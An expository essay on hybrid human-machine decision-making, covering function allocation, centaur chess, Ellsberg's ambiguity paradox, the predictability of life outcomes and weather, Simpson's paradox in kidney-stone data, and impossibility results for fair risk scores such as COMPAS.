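# Combining Human Judgement with Machine Computation on Ambiguous and Paradoxical Problems, and the Opacity of Hybrid Systems

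## Where the idea comes from and the terms it uses

In a hybrid decision system, a person and a machine both contribute to one decision. The usual argument for pairing them is that machines calculate quickly and consistently, while people can exercise judgement, which means reaching a conclusion without following a fully stated rule. Judgement ought to matter most when a question has more than one reasonable reading, the outcome is hard to forecast, or the requirements conflict. Researchers have studied such pairings since the 1950s under names including function allocation, man-computer symbiosis and hybrid intelligence.

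Suppose a radiologist screening mammograms for breast cancer thinks that a small cluster of bright specks on a scan is harmless. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, gives the same scan a 70% probability of cancer. She looks again, then either calls the patient back for more tests or files the scan as clear.

### The basic terms

The radiologist is a human in the loop if nothing happens to the patient until she approves it. If the software instead files the scans it rates as clear while she watches, and its decisions take effect unless she stops them, she is on the loop. Human Rights Watch made the same distinction for weapons in 2012, between those that need a human command to fire and those that can fire without one but that a human can stop. Both terms describe the person's authority and don't guarantee that she thinks about the decision, so a radiologist who approves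 every output without looking at the scan is still in the loop.

Ground truth is the answer later accepted as correct, which people use to score decisions. When a patient is called back after a scan, a biopsy may supply it within weeks, but if the scan was recorded as clear, the answer may take years to emerge and sometimes never does.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it assigns a given probability happen at that rate, whatever the probability. If the classifier is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 scans it marks "70%" will show cancer. A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. If one scan in a hundred shows cancer, a program that printed "1%" on every scan would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which scans show cancer.

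Two further terms describe what the pairing gains. Augmentation means that the combination does better than the person alone. Synergy means that it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone, and many papers call this complementarity. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write the two as differences in performance P, with H for the human and A for the artificial part:

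augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose the radiologist alone is right on 80 of 100 difficult scans, the classifier alone on 90, and the two together on 86. Augmentation, the gain over the radiologist alone, is +6, and synergy, the gain over the better partner, is −4. A hospital that compares her results before and after it buys the software will see an improvement, but not that the software alone would have scored higher. This pattern is common. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, as Ciancarini and Pareschi summarise it, found augmentation on average but no average advantage over the better partner.

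Some writers use "hybrid" more loosely, applying it to the chess program AlphaZero because it combines a neural network's learned evaluations with an explicit search through future moves, although no person takes part. People and programs can also coordinate while keeping separate roles, as the radiologist and her classifier do. Or they can depend on each other so closely that the decision has something like a single source, which Ciancarini and Pareschi call Centaurian, after the half-human creature of Greek myth. They treat timing as a separate matter. Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then played better without the machine. This is augmentation, but nobody can test it for synergy, because there is no machine-alone score for how much a person learns.

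### From the Fitts list to mixed initiative

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. He and nine co-authors wanted a general answer to the question of which jobs should go to people and which to machines, and they drew up eleven comparisons. Engineers still call the result the Fitts list, and de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint it. In paraphrase:

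| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
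| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. As they warned, machines changed, and parts of their list of things people did better are now out of date. Computers overtook people at long-term storage decades ago, and the radiologist's classifier exists because machines became good at recognising patterns of light. Judgement is harder to remove from the list, partly because the word alone doesn't specify what would count as a machine having it.

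Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people. Early critics pointed out that this rule doesn't cover tasks that both do well or that neither does. Dekker and Woods rejected the idea of fixed strengths. They argued that giving part of a job to a computer changes the part that remains and creates new human weaknesses that designers often fail to anticipate. A radiologist who checks flagged scans all day has a different job from one who searches every scan herself. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough theory of what gets automated and why. They have a point, since better performance does drive most automation. But a theory about who should get a task offers little help when people and machines work on the same task.

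The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider envisaged people and computers working on the same task. In the spring and summer of 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. On one occasion he needed several hours to convert six sets of measurements into comparable form, and then a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that this was a sample of one. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) used these findings to propose a division of labour that people still repeat. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work between decisions, such as turning a hypothesis into a model, running it against data and plotting the graph. People would also deal with very improbable situations, because their combined probability is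 too large to neglect.

He assumed that people should do the judging, although Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinicians with statistical formulas had already given grounds to doubt this. He also expected computers to accept "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, which is the work that the classifier now does. He conceded that machines alone would do the thinking in the distant future, and allowed perhaps 15 years for using the partnership before then, adding that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

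In the paper, Licklider thought that the contributions of a person and a computer would blend so completely in many operations that an analyst would struggle to separate them. This could make a joint decision hard to trace. He gave the example of a person and a computer who both come up with relevant precedents, after which the computer suggests a course of action that the person already favoured by intuition.

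Fitts and Licklider both divided the work between people and machines in advance. By the 1990s engineers were moving away from fixed divisions. Rouse asked in 1994 why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could often do it acceptably, and the field moved towards dynamic allocation, in which a task passes between person and machine as the workload changes. In the same decade software designers adopted the term mixed-initiative for systems in which either party may take the next step. For example, a calendar program that finds a proposed meeting in an email might book it, ask first or do nothing, depending on how likely the user is to want it booked. Engineers also began to split a decision into stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing, acting) and to set the degree of automation separately for each. These changes match the work better to the person and the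 machine, but they also add handovers that anyone reconstructing what happened must trace.

### The chess teams

Chess provided the most famous evidence for human-machine teams and, later, a good reason for caution. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, suggested that players use chess programs, called engines, as partners. He called the format advanced chess and tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998, with each player using a PC. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. The match with computers ended 3–3, and he concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The match had only six games, and it could not show synergy because neither team faced an engine playing alone.

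The 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess came closer to a test, because people could enter with any mix of teammates and computers. By Kasparov's account, Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs running three computers won the event, ahead of grandmasters with better machines. Kasparov credited the amateurs' process, saying they were unusually good at directing their computers to analyse the right positions deeply. The story spread well beyond chess, and by 2016 the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, was talking about "centaur warfighting".

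The series ran to eight events by 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that a human-machine team consistently took first place, though the winner of the second event was Hydra's own entry. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis from 2013, used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 team performances from the series with 849 by engines alone from the same years. Ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, teams took 85 of the top 100 places. Ranked by the average size of their errors, they were slightly behind the engines. About half of the engine performances came from matches with longer thinking times, which puts the teams at a disadvantage in the comparison. Even allowing for that, the two groups look much closer than in Kasparov's account.

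Shoresh and Loewenstein wanted to know where a team's advantage could come from, so they simulated one. Maia, a neural network trained to imitate strong amateur players, stood in for the human. Its partner was Leela, a network that had learned only by playing against itself. Whenever the two preferred different moves, a "manager" program chose between them, and each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with one point for a win and half for a draw. The average scores for partners of nearly equal strength were:

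| Who chose the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Manager using Stockfish's evaluations, shallow search | 0.48 |
| The same manager at its best, with deeper search | 0.50 |
| Manager trained only on game results | 0.54 |
| "Oracle" that simulates how the game would continue | 0.80 |

A manager that picked at random scored between the two partners. A manager trained on results started with no knowledge of chess and was given only the position, not the suggested moves, yet it chose between the partners better than the expert did. Knowing when to trust each partner seems to have mattered more than knowing chess.

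The experimenters then used stronger versions of Leela. Both managers still produced synergy after the first increase in strength, but neither did in the two more unequal teams. The oracle still found large gains, so the weaker partner was still suggesting some valuable moves, but a manager without the oracle's view of the future couldn't identify them. No real people took part in these experiments, and a real person can do things that Maia can't, such as checking three engines' suggestions against each other.

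Engines are now far stronger than any human player. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best human-machine team finished third. If people still add something, it should show in correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and consult engines freely. Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, is gloomy about the game in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017 he could still beat the reigning Russian champion with a new opening move that he had thought of and a computer had confirmed. He won two games in the world final, one because of a clerical error and the other, according to a commenter in the forum thread *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, because his opponent quit. Against Sergey Osipov, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to induce the advance of a single pawn, a plan beyond the engines'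 horizon, but the game was still a draw.

Nickel (2025), a correspondence grandmaster, writes in *Not all draws are the same* that by November 2025 draws made up around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments. That doesn't prove that the human partner is useless, because two equally good teams would also draw. Engines draw without any human help too, and the Top Chess Engine Championship starts its games from risky, unbalanced openings to get more decisive results, according to The Spectator Australia. One participant in the forum thread proposes a cleaner test, in which Edwards and his equipment would play against an unmodified engine operated by a novice. Nobody in the thread reports such a match. Until someone plays one, the fair conclusion is that any remaining human edge in choosing moves is small.

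Ciancarini and Pareschi explain that the human contribution might even be negative, because someone who overrules a much stronger machine is more likely to spoil its choice than to improve it. They also think people can contribute in a different way, and cite Krakowski and colleagues' 2023 study of chess tournaments. In that study, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once strong engines entered the game, and skill at selecting and tuning engines began to matter.

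It is unclear how far this lesson applies outside chess. Chess has complete rules, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes what counts as a win. The radiologist's hard cases lack some of these features, and a judge deciding a sentence may lack all of them. For decisions like theirs, it matters both whether the pairing gives better answers than the person or the machine would give alone, and whether anyone can tell how it reached them. A hospital might know that its radiologists find more cancers with the classifier, while nobody, including the radiologist, could say whether the specks or the 70% made her call a particular patient back.

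## Ambiguity and unpredictability

The radiologist's scan can be hard to judge for two reasons. The question may be unclear, because the hospital hasn't decided whether she should find every cancer or only those that would harm the patient if left alone. Or the question may be clear, such as whether the specks will have spread in five years, but nothing on today's scan shows the answer. The first is a form of ambiguity, a term that also covers clear questions whose probabilities nobody knows. The second is unpredictability, a limit on how well anyone can forecast the outcome from the information available.

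Ambiguity and unpredictability can occur separately. A fair coin toss is unpredictable, but the question and the odds are clear. A school might forecast next year's exam results quite well and still not know whether its "best teacher" is the one whose pupils score highest or improve most. More data can reveal unknown odds and sometimes improve a forecast, but it can't resolve an ambiguity such as which cancers a hospital wants to find.

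### Known and unknown odds

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down this year, but it knows roughly how many in 10,000 will, so it can treat the losses as a regular cost. A company launching the first product of its kind has no earlier launches to count. The classifier's 70% is a risk in Knight's sense if the program is calibrated on scans like the one the radiologist is reading. If the hospital has just bought a different scanner, the program will still print 70%, but nobody yet knows how often patients with that score will have cancer.

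Frank Ramsey and later Leonard Savage offered a way around Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty by inferring people's probabilities from the bets they are willing to make. If someone's bets obey certain rules, an observer can work out the probability that person assigns to any event, even one with no statistics behind it. Savage called one of these rules the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that payment shouldn't affect which bet a person prefers.

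In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a case in which many reasonable people break the rules and don't want to be corrected. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
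| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People choose between I and II, and then between III and IV. Ellsberg, who gathered his answers informally, reported that a very common response is to prefer I to II and IV to III.

No set of probabilities fits both choices. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the chances of red, black and yellow, someone who prefers I to II and is going by the odds must think that *r* > *b*. Preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. Since *r* is known to be 1/3, black's chance would have to be both below and above 1/3. This is true whatever the size of the prize. No set of probabilities fits the opposite pair of choices, II and III, for the same reason.

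Bets I and IV have known odds. Bet I has a 1/3 chance of winning and bet IV a 2/3 chance, whereas bet II could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for this quality of the information, which depends on how much there is, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. Economists later developed rules that lead to choosing I and IV, including the max-min expected utility model that *A Variation on Ellsberg* applies to a related experiment. Under this model, the decision-maker considers every set of probabilities that the evidence allows, finds the lowest average payoff for each bet, and chooses the bet with the highest minimum. For Ellsberg's urn, the minimums for bets I to IV are about $33, $0, $33 and $67, so the rule selects I over II and IV over III.

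It is still fair to ask whether these people are making a mistake. The statistician Howard Raiffa thought they might just need more practice with the axioms, but when Ellsberg tested Savage himself, Savage wanted to keep the choices that violated them. A simple argument supports the axioms. If one draw settles all the bets, I and IV together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do II and III together. Someone who pays $1 to swap II for I and another $1 to swap III for IV therefore spends $2 and still gets the same $100. The argument is weaker when a person faces only one such choice, as a patient deciding about an operation usually does.

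In a hybrid decision system, the program can calculate the limits on the probability of drawing a black ball from the urn, which are 0 and 2/3. If it reported only its best guess, it would give 1/3 for both red and black, and the person reading the two figures couldn't tell that one came from a count and the other from ignorance. The person might add a hunch about who filled the urn and whether they meant to trick anyone, as Ellsberg suggests. If there is no clue of that kind, someone has to draw balls to learn about the mixture, because neither the person nor the program can work it out by reasoning.

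### When the goal is unclear

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1973 about what he called ill-structured problems. With these, unlike a bet on the urn, people can't say in advance what counts as success. One of his examples was an architect designing a house. The client finds out what he wants partly by reacting to sketches, so there is no complete test for a good design at the start. The architect makes progress by separating out smaller problems that have clear tests, such as where to put the stairs. Simon thought that most problems are ill-structured until somebody prepares them for a solver.

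Simon saw no reason why a program couldn't both prepare the problems and solve them, so he didn't conclude that the preparation should be left to people.

In the same year, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described a harder class of problems, called wicked problems. These have no final formulation and no point at which the work is finished, and their solutions are better or worse instead of true or false. Poverty might be a shortage of income, skills or jobs, and choosing one of these definitions partly determines the remedy. Attempts are also hard to undo, so a city can't build a motorway through a neighbourhood as an experiment. The people affected often want incompatible things.

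Preparing a problem for a machine can change the problem without anyone noticing. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Przegalinska points out in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* that this was misleading because patients of different races used healthcare differently for reasons other than need. The algorithm could have predicted cost perfectly and still sent help to the wrong patients. A person could have noticed that cost isn't the same as need, but people had also chosen cost as the measure.

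Organisations may not choose their questions very deliberately. In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed the garbage can model, in which an organisation's goals are vague, its members don't know what causes what, and decisions depend on which problems and solutions happen to come up together. A hospital might buy a classifier because a salesman called while its managers were worrying about waiting lists. Dariusz Jemielniak has used the model to argue that organisations need a flexible human judgement that AI erodes. Przegalinska replies that the model describes human organisations, including their ability to decide badly for political reasons. She grants that an AI system built for a narrow task can't ask whether the problem is framed correctly. But she says many people in organisations don't ask this either, and cites Diane Vaughan's study of how NASA's routines suppressed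 the warning signs before the Challenger disaster. Her argument weakens the case for trusting people by default, though it doesn't show that a team of people and AI would reframe problems any better, and she calls the evidence on that mixed.

Trianni, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful in *Hybrid Collective Intelligence for Decision Support in Complex Open-Ended Domains*. They propose collecting varied answers from groups of experts and using AI to handle large bodies of knowledge and help reason over the experts' answers. Their two case studies are medical diagnosis and adaptation to climate change. A later test can often reveal the right diagnosis, but there may be no right answer for a coastal town choosing between a sea wall and moving inland. A program can estimate the cost and flood risk of each plan, and the residents can explain what they would hate to lose. If the residents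 still disagree after accepting the same forecasts, neither more calculation nor better intuition will settle the matter, and the town will need a fair way to choose.

### Missing information

Even with a clear question, a forecast can fail because the facts that decide the outcome aren't in the data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known test of this for human lives, the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict the same outcomes, such as the child's school grades or whether the family had been evicted, for the other half.

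The organisers scored each entry by R², which compares its squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables an expert had picked was only slightly worse. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, so averaging them helped little.

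Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, then went to see some of the families. They started from a standard way of splitting a forecaster's expected squared error:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Children who give identical survey answers will still have different grades. The spread of those grades around the group's average is the irreducible error. Nobody can remove it from those answers alone, whether with a neural network or thirty years' experience as a teacher. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the group's true average, and better methods or more cases can shrink it. The term "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because a new survey question could split the group and reduce the spread.

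The researchers conducted 114 interviews with 40 families, choosing many children whose grades the best algorithm had predicted poorly. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. When his mother found out, she sent him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. In another family, a girl's father had died. These events happened after the survey's last questions at age nine, so the data could not have included them. The survey also missed facts it could have measured, but the interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have improved predictions for most children.

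Six outcomes are a small sample. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was only 0.01. Height at 15 was more predictable, but the child's sex and height at age nine predicted it almost as well as the best model did. The researchers used ordinary machine-learning methods, so newer ones might do better, and they have analysed only half of the sample so far.

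A person can help most with this kind of unpredictability by supplying facts. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study by Sivak and others in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger government register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Asking that question helped more than intuition or computing power. But asking Charles or his mother when he was nine would not have revealed the basement.

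### Small differences that grow

Some systems can be hard to predict even when a forecaster knows almost everything about their current state. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny errors in describing today's atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless, which became known as the butterfly effect. The familiar limit of about two weeks comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error is eight times as large after 15 days. Halving the error in today's measurements extends the forecast by only five days, so each further gain is harder to achieve.

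This limit has become less certain. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, until they came much closer to what had really happened. The forecasts included two for each day of 2020. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill lasted for 33 days. Finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome, so nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time. The same starting conditions cut a second AI model's error by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments were making up for GraphCast's own faults. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) also found that four recent AI models struggled to reproduce the rapid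 early growth of very small errors, and using a model with that fault to measure the limit could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

The practical limit of forecasting has moved. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's model forecast hurricanes three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead, an improvement that would usually take about a decade. The model also produces 1,000 possible versions of each storm. A small change in the starting conditions can send a hurricane to a different city, so it helps forecasters to see how many versions go there.

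Some of what had seemed to be inherent unpredictability in the weather was, in Lundberg and colleagues' terms, learning error. The model uses much coarser data than the specialised hurricane models do, and Google DeepMind says that nobody yet fully understands why this is enough. The result is also a reason for caution about the Fragile Families findings. Missing information is the most likely explanation when 160 teams make similar mistakes, but hurricane forecasters might once have explained their own models' errors in the same way.

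### Forecasts that change the outcome

People, unlike hurricanes, respond to forecasts about them, which creates a kind of unpredictability that better measurement can't remove. Suppose a traffic app forecasts that a share *p* of drivers will use a bridge this evening. Drivers who see a high figure go another way, so the share who actually use the bridge is 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the app announces 80%, only 32% use it. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

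In a 1954 paper about election polls, Simon showed that a forecast can stay true after people react to it whenever the public's response changes smoothly with the published figure. That forecast can then be calculated if someone knows how people will react, and a person who knows the drivers might supply that knowledge. If a traffic app can only announce "jammed" or "clear", and everyone acts on the announcement, there may be no announcement that comes true.

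Even after the event, it can be hard to tell whether a prediction was right. A hospital program warns that a patient is about to get worse, the nurses treat him, and he recovers. The warning may have saved him or it may have been a false alarm, and neither the nurses nor the program can determine what would have happened without it. Comparing wards that receive warnings with wards that don't can show whether the warnings help on average.

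### Whether intuition does better

Most of the evidence here is against the idea that an experienced person can sense the answer when outcomes are unpredictable. People often defend intuition this way, arguing that calculation needs clear goals and known odds. Przegalinska cites an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as well as a commercial program called COMPAS did, and she concludes that neither was adequate. Intuition about people can work if it has developed under good conditions, but it can't predict an event that hasn't left any trace yet.

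Hurricane forecasting gives intuition a better chance, because specialists at the US National Hurricane Center see many storms and soon learn how each one turned out. They also see the output of Google DeepMind's AI model before they issue a forecast. But *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to September 6 the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. It had also been more accurate at most forecast ranges the year before. People and machines together therefore predicted storms' paths less accurately than the best machine alone.

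For storm strength, the AI model only matched the official forecast, and the most accurate guide was HCCA, a program that blends several models and corrects their biases. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the AI model correctly predicted the path of Hurricane Isaias, which reached Florida in October, from the start, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana, but that the center's own blend was better on strength. Lowry adds that a rival AI model from the European weather centre had been worse at predicting strength than simple historical averages. Knowing which model to believe therefore still has some value, although a program such as HCCA can do part of that job.

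Dan Brown, who runs the center's forecasting operations, argues in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the specialist is now "more important than ever". One of his reasons is that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure. The specialist's advantage here comes from having more information, and engineers may find ways to give a model the same data.

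The specialists also decide how steady a forecast should be, which is harder to automate. A model's predicted landfall can change every six hours, while forecasters deliberately change theirs more slowly, waiting to see whether a shift lasts. Lowry says the center knows this makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate. During Hurricane Lowell in September, the AI model's path errors were much smaller than the center's, but its early forecasts shifted far more. An official who has to decide whether to evacuate a city may prefer a steady forecast that is slightly less accurate. A program could easily smooth its own forecasts, but someone would still have to decide how many miles of error to accept for a steadier one. That decision depends on what the forecast is for, which the tables of average error that rank the center below the model don't take into account.

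## Paradoxical problems

In a paradoxical problem, steps or requirements that each look reasonable lead to conflicting answers. The hurricane center faces a mild version because it wants its forecasts to be both accurate and steady, and it can't fully achieve both. Other conflicts aren't apparent until someone does the arithmetic. One more fact may resolve a conflict, or people may have to give up something they wanted.

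### One table, two answers

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared treatments for kidney stones in 1,052 patients. They counted a treatment as successful if, three months later, the stones had gone or were smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery (treatment A) succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Removing the stones through a small puncture in the back (treatment B) succeeded in 289 of 350 and cost about half as much. B looks like the better treatment until someone divides the patients by the size of their stones:

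| Stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large stones but worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happened because large stones are harder to clear with either treatment, and doctors used A on 263 of the 343 patients with large stones but only 87 of the 357 with small ones. A's overall success rate therefore reflects mostly hard cases and B's mostly easy ones.

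A fairer comparison estimates how each treatment would have done on all 700 patients, of whom 51% had small stones:

A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% ≈ 83%

B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% ≈ 78%

The order of the two success rates has reversed. On this evidence a patient should prefer A, even if she doesn't know the size of her stones.

The more detailed table is not always the right one to use. The same numbers could come from a trial in which a coin toss decided whether each patient got drug A or drug B, and the rows show patients' blood pressure a week later, with "normal" in place of "small" and "raised" in place of "large". In that trial, 270 of the 350 patients on drug B have normal blood pressure after a week, compared with only 87 on drug A. Lowering blood pressure is part of how B helps people recover. Comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure leaves out that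 benefit, so a patient should go by the bottom row and choose B.

The same numbers can support opposite choices, so no calculation on the table alone can settle which comparison to use. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) describes how teachers who had long used the paradox to show why people need statistics began using it to show where statistics is not enough and causal knowledge is needed. The size of the stones affected both the doctors' choice of treatment and the result, so a fair comparison has to adjust for it. Blood pressure was a consequence of the drug, so adjusting for it would hide part of the drug's effect.

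That causal knowledge doesn't have to come from a person. A program could infer from the dates in a hospital's records that doctors measured the stones before they chose a treatment. A language model trained on medical textbooks can supply the fact that large stones are harder to clear. A randomised trial makes the question easier still, because the size of the stones can't influence which treatment a coin toss picks. Programs that try to work out causes from patterns of association would fail on this table. Size, treatment and success are all associated with one another, and every causal ordering of three such variables can fit the numbers equally well.

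People need outside information too, and Pearl warns that intuition alone easily leads them into the paradox. A surgeon has an advantage because she was there when someone chose the treatment. She may remember that colleagues never offered open surgery to frail patients, even if nobody wrote this down. In that case, the corrected figures of 83% and 78% would also be misleading. Charig and colleagues reported a third treatment, which breaks up stones with shock waves and succeeded in 92% of 328 patients. Before choosing it over the other two, a patient would want to know who had received it and why.

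### Requirements that can't all be met

The kidney-stone paradox goes away once people know what caused what, but other conflicts remain even when everyone agrees on the facts. COMPAS, the commercial program that untrained people matched in Dressel and Farid's experiment, scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

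Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they are connected by an equation with four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk score who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk score.
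- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk score.

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation is just a matter of counting. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and suppose that the program has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
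| Reoffenders with a high-risk score (70% of them) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone with a high-risk score, if 70% of them reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk score | 150 | 60 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A high-risk score is equally reliable in both groups, and the program identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in the first group who won't reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk score as those in the second.

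A designer could make the false-positive rates equal, but only by making another measure unequal. Suppose the program also gave high-risk scores to 30% of the second group's non-reoffenders. With those 240 people added to the 140 reoffenders it catches, only 37% of the group's high-risk defendants would reoffend. A judge would then have good reason to give the score less weight for that group. If the designer kept the PPV at 0.7 in both groups, the highest false-positive rate the groups could share would be about 11%. To reach that rate, the program would have to catch every reoffender in the second group but only a quarter of those in the first.

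In the data Chouldechova used on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, the equation gives a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants when PPV and FNR are the same for both groups. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants.

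Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Call the average score *y* for reoffenders and *x* for non-reoffenders. Then, in each group:

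*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*

which rearranges to

*x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The last two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, this is possible only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means that the program predicts everyone's future perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold only with perfect prediction or equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the conditions are relaxed slightly, prediction must still be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. Near-perfect prediction of what people will do is unrealistic, given the Fragile Families results.

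The theorem still holds when a judge is involved, because it applies to any method of giving people scores. Kleinberg and colleagues note that human decision-makers face the same constraint. The radiologist faces it too, because breast cancer is more common in older women. If she catches the same share of cancers in older and younger patients, and her callbacks are equally reliable for both, she must call back a larger share of healthy older women than of healthy younger women.

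Calculation can show the drawbacks of each option, but a person still has to choose between them. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical idea that statistics can't define. The right choice also depends on what the score is used for. If a high score means a longer sentence, a false positive does serious harm. Some courts instead use scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, where a false positive means someone receives help they didn't need.

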